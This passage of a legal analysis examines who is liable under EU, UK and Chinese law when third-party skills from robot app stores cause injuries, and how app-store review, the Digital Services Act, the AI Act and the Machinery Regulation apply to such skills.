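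On all three routes where the platform maker is not liable, the neighbour still has a strict liability claim against the two-person firm, because the skill is software and therefore a product. But the neighbour loses the defendant that can pay, so the owner's choice of a menu setting, which the neighbour knew nothing about, can decide whether the neighbour receives the 60,000 euros. This is the least attractive feature of a rule based on consent. The alternative is to make companies that keep their robots open pay for software they had no part in, and some would respond by closing their robots.

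Updates complicate the answers further. Suppose the firm changed the skill after the platform maker approved it but before the accident. If the new version came through the store, the platform maker is very probably liable, because consent to a third party's updates counts as control under recital 18. If the skill instead fetched new weights directly from the firm's server, and the store's rules allow this, the platform maker has consented in advance. If the rules forbid it, the platform maker can argue that it consented to a different skill. The neighbour can reply that the platform maker agreed to connect this skill to the robot and left the skill able to replace itself. The neighbour's argument is slightly better, but a court could accept either.

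Removing a skill from the store does not undo the platform maker's consent to the copies owners already installed. Suppose the platform maker removed "carry hot drinks" because of complaints about spills, but left the installed copies running when it could have disabled them. It would be in a worse position than before the removal, because it would have known about the danger.

### Who pays for the broken robot

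Suppose the skill also makes the robot step backwards and fall down the stairs, damaging the 8,000-euro robot beyond repair. As with the dance that broke the robot's arm, the owner can claim this loss from the skill's developer under the directive only if the skill was outside the platform maker's control. According to the Bundesregierung, the directive excludes the claim for a skill within that control even if people would regard the skill as a separate product.

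The owner and the neighbour therefore have opposite interests in whether the skill was within the platform maker's control. The neighbour wants it to have been, because the platform maker is a defendant with money. The owner wants it to have been outside that control, because otherwise the owner has no claim for the robot.

The exclusion exists because contract law already covers the dispute between buyer and seller when a product destroys only itself. That makes sense for a washing machine with a bad pump, since the buyer paid one seller one price for the whole machine, but less sense for a robot and a skill that the owner bought from two companies a year apart. The exclusion depends on the same definition of control that Schmidt-Kessel reads broadly. If the power to send updates were enough to establish control, owners who sideload skills would lose their claim for the robot as well.

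The sideloading owner's advantage is limited. The two-person firm may be no more able to pay for a damaged robot than for a burn injury, and a court can reduce the claim if the owner was also at fault, perhaps for running the skill at the top of the stairs despite a warning.

### A dancing robot turned cook

A skill can also change a robot so much that the law treats the result as a new product with a new manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially counts as the manufacturer of the whole product. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) puts such modifiers in the first tier of possible defendants, so an injured person does not have to sue the original manufacturer first.

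In a hypothetical case, a company sells a humanoid as a stage performer, and its risk assessment covers kicks, falls and spectators who come too close. A restaurant buys one, sideloads a cooking skill and puts the robot in its open kitchen, where it fries onions in hot oil. The robot swings a pan too quickly and burns a customer at the counter.

Whether the change was substantial depends first on product safety law. For machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines a substantial change as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make necessary either guards or protective devices that require changes to the machine's existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

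The cooking skill easily meets the first conditions. It is a digital change, the manufacturer planned for the robot to perform on stage rather than cook, and hot oil is a new hazard. The need for further protection is harder to establish. It exists if someone has to add a sensor that stops the arm when a person reaches over the stove, and must change the robot's safety layer to do so. The robot may also need new limits to stay upright while holding a pan, since a 3-kilogram pan held half a metre in front of a 35-kilogram robot moves their combined centre of mass forward by about 4 centimetres. But if the existing limits on speed and balance are sufficient, the change is not substantial, despite the new hazard.

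The directive's own test applies only where safety law sets no threshold. Under that test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk. The cook would meet this test without any discussion of sensors or pans. Wagner would go further and treat every modification that affects the safety of even one part as substantial. For robots, this is difficult to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition, which takes precedence under the directive.

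A "carry hot drinks" skill on a general-purpose household robot is a much weaker case for substantial modification. A company that sells a robot to fetch and carry has presumably considered that it will carry hot things. The more tasks the original risk assessment covers, the fewer skills can count as substantial modifications. A platform maker might therefore be tempted to write a narrow assessment, so that others become the manufacturers of the robots their skills modify. This would be risky because a court also considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the robot, and a store full of kitchen skills would make cooking very easy to foresee.

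If the cooking skill is a substantial modification, the restaurant probably becomes the robot's manufacturer when it installs the skill. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product that was not on the market before. The restaurant bought its robot from a shop, but Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Changing a robot's purpose can also make a company a provider under the EU AI Act, though the conditions are different.

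A business that buys dancing robots, installs the cooking skill and sells them as kitchen robots is the clearest case of a manufacturer under Article 8(2), because it does what a professional car tuner does. An owner who cooks with the same robot at home is not a manufacturer under that article, because they are not acting commercially. Wagner reaches the same conclusion about someone who turns a pickup truck into a sports car in their free time and then sells it. The Machinery Regulation also exempts non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use.

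It is less clear whether the cooking skill's developer becomes the manufacturer of every robot on which someone installs the skill. Recital 40 applies the rules on modification to software, and the developer designed the change and profits from it. But Article 8(2) requires the modifier to supply the modified product or put it into service. The developer supplied only the skill, and the restaurant decided to turn this robot into a cook. The more natural view is that the developer remains the manufacturer of the skill alone. The answer matters to the burned customer mainly if the skill was sound and the robot's wrist failed, because the developer is strictly liable for a defective skill either way.

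The restaurant can avoid liability for such a failure if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the robot that the modification did not affect. This should be easy if the battery catches fire while the robot is charging. The wrist is a harder case because the cooking skill did not alter it, but the manufacturer designed it to wave on a stage, not to lift heavy pans all evening. Schmidt-Kessel argues that the defence should not apply if the modification increased the risk from an unaltered part. This must be right, because otherwise a restaurant could overload every joint of a robot and avoid liability on the ground that it had not altered them.

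The company that built the dancing robot remains liable for defects the robot had when it was sold. If the cooking skill came from the company's own store, the modification was probably within its control. The restaurant would then not become the manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the company could not argue that the danger arose only after the sale. The directive is inconsistent about smaller changes, because its concept of control covers any modification but Article 11(2) removes the defence only for substantial ones. Wagner would hold the manufacturer liable for every modification it agreed to. The inconsistency hardly matters for skills, because Article 11(2) also removes the defence for software.

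Article 8(2) is also evidence that the power to send updates does not always amount to control. If it did, nobody could modify a connected robot outside its manufacturer's control. A restaurant that converted a dancing robot into a cooking robot against the original manufacturer's wishes would never become its manufacturer, as long as that company could still send the robot updates.

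## What a store takes on when it reviews skills

A platform maker very probably answers for a defective skill from its own store, even if nobody there ever ran the skill. A store operator still has to decide how closely to examine a skill such as "carry hot drinks" before offering it to owners. Phone app stores have checked other people's software since 2008, but hardly any of that software could move objects near people.

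### How phone stores check apps

Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, developers must submit a finished app that they have tested on a real device, with any server it depends on running. They must also give reviewers a login, an explanation of any features that aren't obvious and any special hardware the app uses. Apple scans the app for malware, and experts review it. Software helps them by comparing apps, looking for malicious patterns and flagging suspicious changes in updates, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Developers can correct and resubmit a rejected app, and Apple reviews updates too. In early 2026 Apple said it was handling more than 200,000 submissions a week and finishing 90% of them within two days.

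Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. In nearly two-thirds of the rejections, Apple cited its rules on performance, which cover faults such as crashes and missing content. It cited its safety rules in only 7%, and those rules also cover offensive content, children's apps and data security. Physical harm is not among the ten grounds Apple cited most often for removing apps already in the store, and the tenth ground accounts for only 158 of about 167,000 removals.

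Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes in its Play store and keeps checking apps after publication. Developers can run some checks themselves before they submit. In 2025 Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. It says it aims to prevent "real-world harm", but its examples are malware, financial fraud, hidden subscriptions and invasions of privacy, none of which involves physical injury.

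Under one rule, Apple can reject any app whose behavior risks physical harm. The rule's examples include apps that claim to measure blood pressure or body temperature using only the phone's sensors, and apps that encourage drunk driving or dangerous challenges. In nearly all of these cases, somebody reads the screen and then does something harmful, like the newspaper reader who left horseradish on the skin for hours. Apple could use the rule to reject a skill that throws tea, but the rule includes no method for finding out whether a skill does that.

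Review also misses some of what it is designed to catch. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had changed them after approval to commit fraud. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) adds that deceptive apps still sometimes get past the reviewers. Tielei Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech demonstrated one way to get past them in *Jekyll on iOS* (2013). They built hidden weaknesses into an app, got it through Apple's review, and then exploited those weaknesses remotely to make it do things the reviewers had never seen, such as secretly taking photos. A robot skill that fetches new weights from its developer's server the day after approval raises the same problem, even if the developer means well.

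Review can still be useful. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, in *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), analysed data from 12 million Android devices. About 0.6% of the apps installed from Google's store were malicious or otherwise unwanted, compared with 3.2% of those from other app stores. The difference is large, though some of it may come from the kinds of developers and users each store attracts.

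The most relevant study for robots concerns insulin dose calculators, because a mistake in one can injure someone who uses it as intended. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (2015), Huckvale and colleagues tested 46 calculators available in app stores. They found that 31 could recommend an inappropriate dose and 42 did not check whether the numbers entered made sense. Apple now requires a dosage calculator to come from the drug's manufacturer, a hospital, a university, a pharmacy or a similar body, or to have a medical regulator's approval. Robot stores could set a similar rule for skills that involve hot liquids, knives or lifting people, but it would shut out many firms with two employees.

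### The British code for app stores

The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers* (2023) is voluntary and divides responsibility among store operators, app developers and operating system developers. Under the code, store operators should publish their security and privacy requirements, check every app and update against them, and give users a way to report malicious apps. They should also contact any developer who has not updated an app for two years. Developers should request only the permissions their app needs, explain why it needs them, and release an update when a library they use receives a security fix. Because store operators set the terms of entry, they should also take reasonable steps to verify that app developers and operating system developers are following the code.

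Much of this would suit robots. If the developer of "carry hot drinks" had to justify every permission, a reviewer could ask why the skill needs to switch off obstacle avoidance. But the code covers security and privacy, not physical safety. An operator has to take down an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious, and the code defines a malicious app as one that *intentionally* seeks to take a user's data, money or control of the device. It sets no deadline for removing a skill that is dangerous but not malicious, such as the two-person firm's.

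The code's deadline for notifying users is also too slow for robots. An operator that removes an app has 30 days to inform users and link to uninstall instructions. If 2,000 households use "carry hot drinks" once a day, their robots will hand over 60,000 more mugs in that time. A code for robot stores would need to let the store disable installed copies, at least until their owners have read a warning.

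### What robot stores have published

TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store* noted at the launch of Unitree's store that it was unclear whether the company would vet uploads as Apple does. Unitree still does not appear to have published rules on which skills it refuses or how it tests them. Its developer manual covers how to package, upload and submit an action and manage later versions, according to *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots* by RoboStore, which resells Unitree's robots. RoboStore mentions no safety test. The store states which robot an action works with and, according to CnTechPost, the minimum system version. These are checks on whether a skill will run, not on whether it is safe for people near the robot.

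OpenMind's own staff wrote all five apps available at its launch, so the company had no outside work to review yet. Robotics and Automation News reports that OpenMind and its hardware partners will define shared interfaces and standards for apps, but describes no review procedure. Hugging Face hosts the apps for Reachy Mini on its general website, where it scans uploaded files for malware. Such a scan would not detect that a baby monitor app fails to wake the parents. LimX's launch publicity doesn't explain what the verification for its Skill Store involves.

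Hardware makers have published more about who bears the risk. Unitree has users of its robot dogs promise to be responsible for all consequences of their actions. DJI, a drone maker, tells developers it is not responsible for the risks of the apps and payloads they build, unless a separate agreement provides otherwise. UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker, requires whoever deploys its robots to assess the site comprehensively beforehand. Terms like these may determine who bears the risk between the companies and their customers, but they do not affect the neighbour's claim.

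Older robot stores worked under easier conditions. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of factory robot arms, certifies other companies' grippers, cameras and software for a catalogue called UR+. The certificate shows that a product works with the arm. Whoever installs the arm must still assess the risks of the whole installation, including the parts it will carry and the people who will work beside it, and a household has nobody to do this assessment. SoftBank also checked apps for Pepper, a wheeled humanoid it began selling in 2015, but Pepper mostly talked and gestured, so its store is a poor guide to reviewing skills that handle boiling water.

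### Why the same skill can pass in one kitchen and fail in another

An insulin calculator gives the same answer to the same numbers on every phone, so a reviewer who tries enough numbers can be fairly sure of finding its mistakes. How a robot skill like "Carry hot drinks" performs depends on things outside its code, such as the shape of the mug, how full it is, the light in the room, and whether the neighbour reaches out early or is looking at a phone. It can also depend on other skills, which may be competing for the arm or slowing down the camera.

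To be 95% confident that the robot spills fewer than one mug in a thousand, a store needs about 3,000 handovers in a row without a spill, by a standard rule of statistics. At one minute each, that takes 50 hours. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three mugs, three fill levels, four positions for the guest and three kinds of lighting make 108 combinations, and testing each of them to this standard would take a robot 225 days without a break. A new version of the skill would need the same tests again. The target is also lenient. At one spill in a thousand, there would be about two spills a day across the 2,000 households, although most of them would not hurt anyone.

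Simulation can run many of these trials in parallel. Simulated guests are too predictable, but a store should still use simulation to reject the worst skills cheaply. A reviewer also needs to find out what the skill is for and what its limits are, which developers often fail to write down. When Xu and colleagues sorted 941 repositories of robot software, 340 had no description of their function.

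A store can reduce what it has to prove by requiring the developer to state the conditions under which the skill is safe, for example "mugs with lids, seated adults", and to submit test records for those conditions. The platform can enforce some of these conditions, for example by refusing to start the skill if the camera detects no lid. The store could then release the skill to 50 robots before offering it to everyone. Google is introducing a related arrangement that lets students and hobbyists distribute apps to a limited number of devices without its full identity check.

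After release, a robot can also report more than a phone can. If the safety layer has to slow the arm in one in ten handovers, the skill is probably too fast, and the store can act before anyone gets burned. The owner would have to agree to share these reports, since they reveal what goes on at home.

### Host, distributor, importer or manufacturer

EU law has no special category for robot stores, so the neighbour's claim depends on which existing role the store performs. A store can have different roles for different skills.

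A store is most protected when it acts as a host, storing what other people upload. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, a host is not liable for illegal content as long as it doesn't know about it. To avoid liability for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it has to act quickly. Software stores can fall under this law. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) contains the figures that the Act requires on illegal-content notices and moderation for the App Store.

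A host keeps its exemption from liability only while it remains an intermediary. In 2011, the Court of Justice held in L'Oréal v eBay that a marketplace loses the exemption for offers it has actively helped to present or promote, because this gives it knowledge of them or control over them. A store that merely sorts skills by category should therefore keep its protection, but it may lose it for a skill such as "carry hot drinks" if it rewrites the description and features the skill in an advertisement.

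Article 8(4) of the directive adds an exception for platforms on which consumers can buy from traders. Such a platform can be liable like a distributor if it presents a product in a way that makes an average consumer believe the platform itself supplies it, or that the trader acts under the platform's authority or control. The recitals of the Digital Services Act give examples, such as marketing a product in the platform's own name or failing to display the trader's identity clearly. A robot store's design can easily create this impression. RoboStore says, for instance, that running a downloaded action on the G1 is supposed to feel the same as running one that came with the robot. It does not matter that the neighbour never saw the store, because the test concerns the average consumer.

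Even then, the neighbour must first ask the platform to identify a manufacturer, importer or other liable company established in the EU, and the platform can usually avoid paying by doing so within one month. If the two-person firm is in Lyon, the store sends its name and address and owes nothing on this basis, even if the firm is bankrupt. The rule therefore helps when the developer is anonymous or outside the EU, but doesn't protect the neighbour from a developer who can't pay. If the firm is in Toronto and has no importer or representative in the EU, the store has nobody to name and may owe the full 60,000 euros. A careful store would therefore refuse developers from outside the EU who have not appointed a representative there. The Digital Services Act already requires all but small marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and other details before letting them sell.

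A store is a distributor in its own right if it is part of the supply chain and itself makes the skill available on the market. It has the same month to name somebody, but the neighbour doesn't have to show that the store's presentation misled anyone. The contract with the developer may help decide whether the store supplies the skill or only introduces the buyer to the developer. Under Apple's *Schedule 2 and 3* (2025), developers appoint Apple as their agent in some regions and as their commissionaire in others. A commissionaire looks much more like a supplier of the product, because it sells in its own name on the developer's behalf, while an agent sells in the developer's name.

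The role of importer is riskier for a store and easier to overlook. The European Union directive defines an importer as anyone who places a product from outside the EU on its market. A store that sells the Toronto firm's skill to Europeans in its own name may fit this definition. It would then be strictly liable from the start and could not avoid liability by naming someone else. The store could argue that the Toronto firm placed the skill on the market itself and used the store only as a channel. This argument is stronger for an agent than for a commissionaire, but no court has yet applied the definition to downloaded skills.

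A store is also the manufacturer of any skill it writes, commissions or sells under its own brand. OpenMind, for example, is the manufacturer of its five launch apps.

| The store's role | When it has this role | Does it owe the neighbour compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Host | It stores and lists other people's skills without taking an active part in selling them | No, unless it knew of the danger or ignored clear signs of it |
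| Platform treated like a distributor | Consumers would think the skill comes from the store or from someone under its control | Only if it fails to name a liable company in the EU within a month |
| Distributor | It supplies the skill itself | Only if it fails to name a liable company or its own supplier within a month |
| Importer | It is the first to supply a foreign skill in the EU | Yes, if the skill was defective |
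| Manufacturer of the skill | It wrote the skill, had it written or put its brand on it | Yes, if the skill was defective |
| Platform maker | It makes the robot and supplied the skill or consented to it | Yes, if the skill was defective |

For a host, the "no" in the table means the exemption protects it. If the host lost the exemption, the neighbour would still need a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence under national law.

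### Does a careful store make itself worse off?

A platform maker's lawyer might advise against reviewing skills, since approval is evidence of consent. If courts accepted this argument, the stores that tried hardest to keep bad skills away from people would be the ones paying damages.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose that without review, the "carry hot drinks" skill would cause ten accidents like the neighbour's before anyone removed it, costing 600,000 euros in total. A review costs 20,000 euros and prevents half of the accidents. The table ignores anything the store might recover from the developer.

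| Rule | Store's cost if it reviews | Store's cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for skills it has reviewed | 320,000 euros | 0 |
| Never liable | 20,000 euros | 0 |
| Liable whether or not it reviews | 320,000 euros | 600,000 euros |

Only the last rule gives the store a financial reason to spend 20,000 euros on preventing 300,000 euros of harm. For a platform maker's own store, the directive comes close to that rule, although approval makes liability somewhat more likely. If the chance of being held liable were 70% for an unreviewed skill and 90% for an approved one, review would still lower the store's expected cost from 420,000 euros to 290,000 euros.

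With the same chances, a review that prevented only one accident in ten would leave the company with an expected cost of 506,000 euros, more than if it had reviewed nothing. A review breaks even if it prevents about a quarter of the accidents. Reviewers can probably reach that level for skills that move the robot too fast or switch off protections. They may not reach it for rare failures of a learned policy, which are the hardest to find by testing. The lawyer's advice is therefore bad for stores that can test properly and less obviously wrong for those that can't. Courts could remove the remaining doubt by treating reviewed and unreviewed skills from a platform maker's own store alike.

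Platform makers also risk liability if they leave bad skills in place, whatever a court decides about consent. Article 7 of the directive requires a court judging whether the robot itself is defective to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the robot. A company that lets anyone upload skills can foresee that some will make the arm swing a full mug too fast. If the company neither checks skills nor limits the arm's speed near people, the neighbour can argue that the robot was unsafe from the start.

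Reviewing skills is less legally risky for independent stores. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. Section 230 in the United States contains the same principle. In 2021, the Court of Justice similarly held that YouTube did not take on an active role merely by using technology to detect infringing videos. But if a reviewer sees the robot spill tea in a test, the reviewer knows about the danger, and the store must act on it. The protection also applies only to the host's exemption, so a platform maker cannot use it to argue that it never consented to a skill.

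For these stores, the greater risk lies in how they advertise the review. A badge reading "Approved by the store" next to a developer's name in small grey type may lead buyers to think the developer works under the store's control. A badge reading "Tested with a 300-millilitre mug and seated adults" next to a clearly visible developer's name gives much less of that impression and is more useful to the owner.

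A store that promises a safety check and then does it badly may face a negligence claim. The nearest precedent concerns TÜV Rheinland, a German company that had certified the quality system of a French breast implant manufacturer. The manufacturer had filled the implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to test the devices or make surprise inspections, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law. The comparison is imperfect because a robot store doesn't perform an official task like TÜV Rheinland's. Still, a national court might well expect a store to take all necessary steps once it has received five complaints about spilled tea.

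The problem is harder with sideloaded skills, which come from outside the store. In the EU, developers can distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, but Apple still checks them in a process called notarization, under guidelines that include most of its physical-harm rule. If a robot maker also approved each outside skill before it could run, it would have trouble denying that it had authorised them. Owners would be safer, but the company would probably be liable for many more skills.

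A platform maker can avoid most of this risk by blocking bad skills instead of approving good ones. Failing to prohibit a skill is not consent, so blocking one skill should not count as consent to the others. Google does something similar on Android with Play Protect, which scans apps from any source. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's store and warned users or blocked the apps. A robot maker could keep a list of skills known to have hurt people and refuse to run them, without vouching for the rest. Because a skill would be listed only after it had hurt someone, the list could not prevent the first injury, but it might prevent later ones.

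### China's rule for platforms

Several of the largest robot stores are Chinese, and the law in China gives them more reason to check skills. Under Article 38 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a platform is jointly and severally liable with the seller if it knows or should know that goods or services sold on it do not meet safety requirements and fails to take the necessary measures. For goods and services that affect consumers' life and health, a platform that fails to check the seller's qualifications, or to protect consumers' safety, bears "corresponding" liability for the resulting harm.

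The legislators argued over that word. An earlier draft made platforms jointly and severally liable in the second case as well. A later one reduced this to supplementary liability, meaning a platform would pay only what the seller could not. After public criticism, the legislators settled on "corresponding liability", which lets the courts decide the platform's share.

Under this law, a store cannot protect itself by refusing to review skills, because "should know" covers dangers it would have noticed with reasonable care, and failing to check can make it liable. But the duty to check qualifications is of limited use for robots. A delivery platform can ask to see a restaurant's licence, but writing a skill such as "carry hot drinks" doesn't require one. The broader duty to protect consumers' safety could include testing skills, but the law does not specify how much testing is enough.

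The article also protects only consumers, and a visiting neighbour who neither bought nor operated the robot may not count as one. The neighbour would then have to rely on China's general rules on product liability and online services, which are not limited to consumers. The E-Commerce Law applies only to business conducted within China, so it could cover a skill from Unitree's store that scalds someone in Hangzhou, but not the same skill in Lyon.

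## Safety duties before anyone is hurt

Safety duties require some of the parties to look for dangers such as spilled tea and reduce them before anyone is hurt, whereas liability determines who pays the neighbour afterwards. A breach of these duties can also help the neighbour's claim, because a court may presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement.

Most safety duties that apply before anyone is hurt come from the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, and the Cyber Resilience Act. These laws overlap, start to apply at different times and use different names for the same company. A change in July 2026 also made most earlier descriptions of how the AI Act applies to robots out of date.

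### Provider and deployer

The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July change did not alter the two main definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not the provider charges money.

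An AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output. A trained policy that uses images of a mug to determine how to move the hand does this, so if "carry hot drinks" is such a policy, the two-person firm is its provider. Someone who sells only recorded movements, such as a dance, is not a provider, even if the movements are dangerous, because playing back a recording involves no inference.

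A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The owner who asks the robot to bring the neighbour tea is acting privately and so is not a deployer. A separate article also exempts private individuals from deployers' duties. A care home whose staff ask the robot to bring a resident tea is a deployer. So is a childminder who uses the robot while doing paid childcare at home, even if it serves only the family in the evening.

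Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists purposes that make a system high-risk, including evaluating what pupils have learned at school. One example would be a "reading coach" skill, with which a robot listens to pupils reading aloud and gives them marks. Its provider will have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The school, as deployer, will have to follow the instructions, put somebody competent in charge of oversight, and keep the logs.

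These duties begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. A skill on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, which may happen soon if its developer updates it every month.

### Becoming the provider of someone else's system

Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, other companies can take on the provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, summarises the ways this can happen as white-labelling a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing a system for a high-risk use.

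If a textbook publisher white-labels "reading coach", selling it under its own brand, it becomes the provider, although it can agree with the developer to divide the duties differently.

A modification is substantial if the first provider did not foresee it in its conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. A company that retrains "reading coach" to decide which class a pupil should join would probably become its provider by substantially modifying it.

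Repurposing is easier to do by accident. Suppose a school buys a harmless "storyteller" skill, which talks with children about books, and starts using its assessments of the children as marks. The system now has a high-risk purpose, and the school has become a provider with a software company's duties, though few schools will realise it.

The first provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but has to help the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help can include handing over documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests. The first provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence is enough to specify this, so most skill developers will probably include one.

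Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement has to set out the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the developer of "reading coach" buys speech recognition from another company, the two need such an agreement. A volunteer who publishes a component under a free licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

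A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of 200,000 euros would pay at most 6,000 euros.

### What changed in July 2026

Article 25 does not apply directly to the "carry hot drinks" skill on a robot that counts as machinery, because of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. The online guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that most coverage discusses only the regulation's first article and so misses its amendments to other laws, including the Machinery Regulation.

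Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. They apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only once the EU has written them into the product's own law. The July regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

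The Commission has to carry over the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For third-party skills, the most important omission is Article 25, the part of the Act that deals with one company building on another's AI. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on who becomes a manufacturer, but it doesn't oblige a skill developer to give the platform maker any information.

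The duties of deployers are also missing. The Commission can add requirements only to the annex on the design and construction of machines, so it cannot require a deployer such as a care home to supervise its robot, even though it can require the manufacturer to build one that staff can supervise.

### Is a skill a safety component?

The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act still classifies as high-risk. AI inside a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an assessment by an outside body.

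The July regulation rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, like a monitor that stops the arm when a hand comes close, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, convenience or automation, but under the next paragraph this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

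The skill "carry hot drinks" qualifies on the second ground because people get burned when it fails, even though its purpose is convenience. Its developer will point to that purpose and could rely on the recitals of the July regulation, which put more weight on purpose, but a recital can't override an article.

The high-risk rules probably still won't cover the skill, because of the condition about outside assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers assess most machines themselves. An outside body must be involved for the categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. Humanoids are not one of these categories, but machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" are. For those machines, the outside body assesses only the embedded safety system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified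 Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A learned safety layer might therefore be high-risk without making the skill that swings the mug high-risk too.

It is also unclear which safety layers this covers. A network that the maker trains once and then freezes does not evolve in the ordinary sense, but the regulation doesn't define the term. This uncertainty gives platform makers a reason to prefer simple fixed limits, which they can assess themselves, over learned monitors. That would be unfortunate, because fixed limits on speed and force are poorly suited to detecting hazards such as hot tea.

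### Where the AI Act still applies to robots

Nearly every home robot has Wi-Fi, which makes it radio equipment, and the radio equipment law is still in Section A. The July regulation prevents this from bringing most robots back under the Act's high-risk rules. If a product needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, that assessment does not make its AI high-risk.

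A skill's purpose can still bring it under the Act. Moving machinery to Section B did not affect the purposes listed in Annex III, so the "reading coach" skill is high-risk whether it runs on a humanoid or a laptop. A care-home skill that reads residents' faces to judge whether they are sad will be high-risk for the same reason. Using that skill to infer carers' emotions at work is already illegal, except for medical or safety reasons. A skill that calculates a resident's insulin dose would normally count as a medical device. Medical devices are in Section A, and the Act's requirements for such devices begin on 2 August 2028.

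Some lighter duties apply to AI that is not high-risk. Providers and deployers must take steps to help their staff understand AI, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The provider of a skill that talks to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A visitor can usually see that a humanoid is a robot, but may not be able to tell whether a person is speaking through it. Authorities have been enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules since 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

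### Duplication or a gap in protection

The case for moving machinery is that two laws would otherwise have regulated the same device. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, gives the example of an autonomous anti-collision system, whose manufacturer might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI and another for the complete machine. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation, so duplicated paperwork is a burden.

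The argument is weaker than it first appears, because the AI Act already let manufacturers include its requirements in the assessment under the product's own law and add AI risks to their existing risk management. So the July regulation spares them a second set of rules and guidance more than a second assessment.

Trade unions object that workers' legal protection will be uncertain until August 2028. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act during that time, but Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that standards cannot create protections that no law guarantees. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the truck doesn't brake. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors or the training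 data caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude systems like this brake.

Under the current definition, the brake is a safety component on both grounds. The two-year wait is not specific to machinery, since the Act's requirements for AI in toys and lifts also start in August 2028. The unions' best point is that the requirements for a forklift or a humanoid will not start on time if the Commission is late. They will start only if the Commission has written them and neither the European Parliament nor the Council has objected, whereas the requirements for lifts will start automatically. EUROGIP likewise concludes that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes.

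### Is a household robot machinery?

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then, so a humanoid that reaches the market on 15 December 2026 comes under the new liability rules but the old safety rules.

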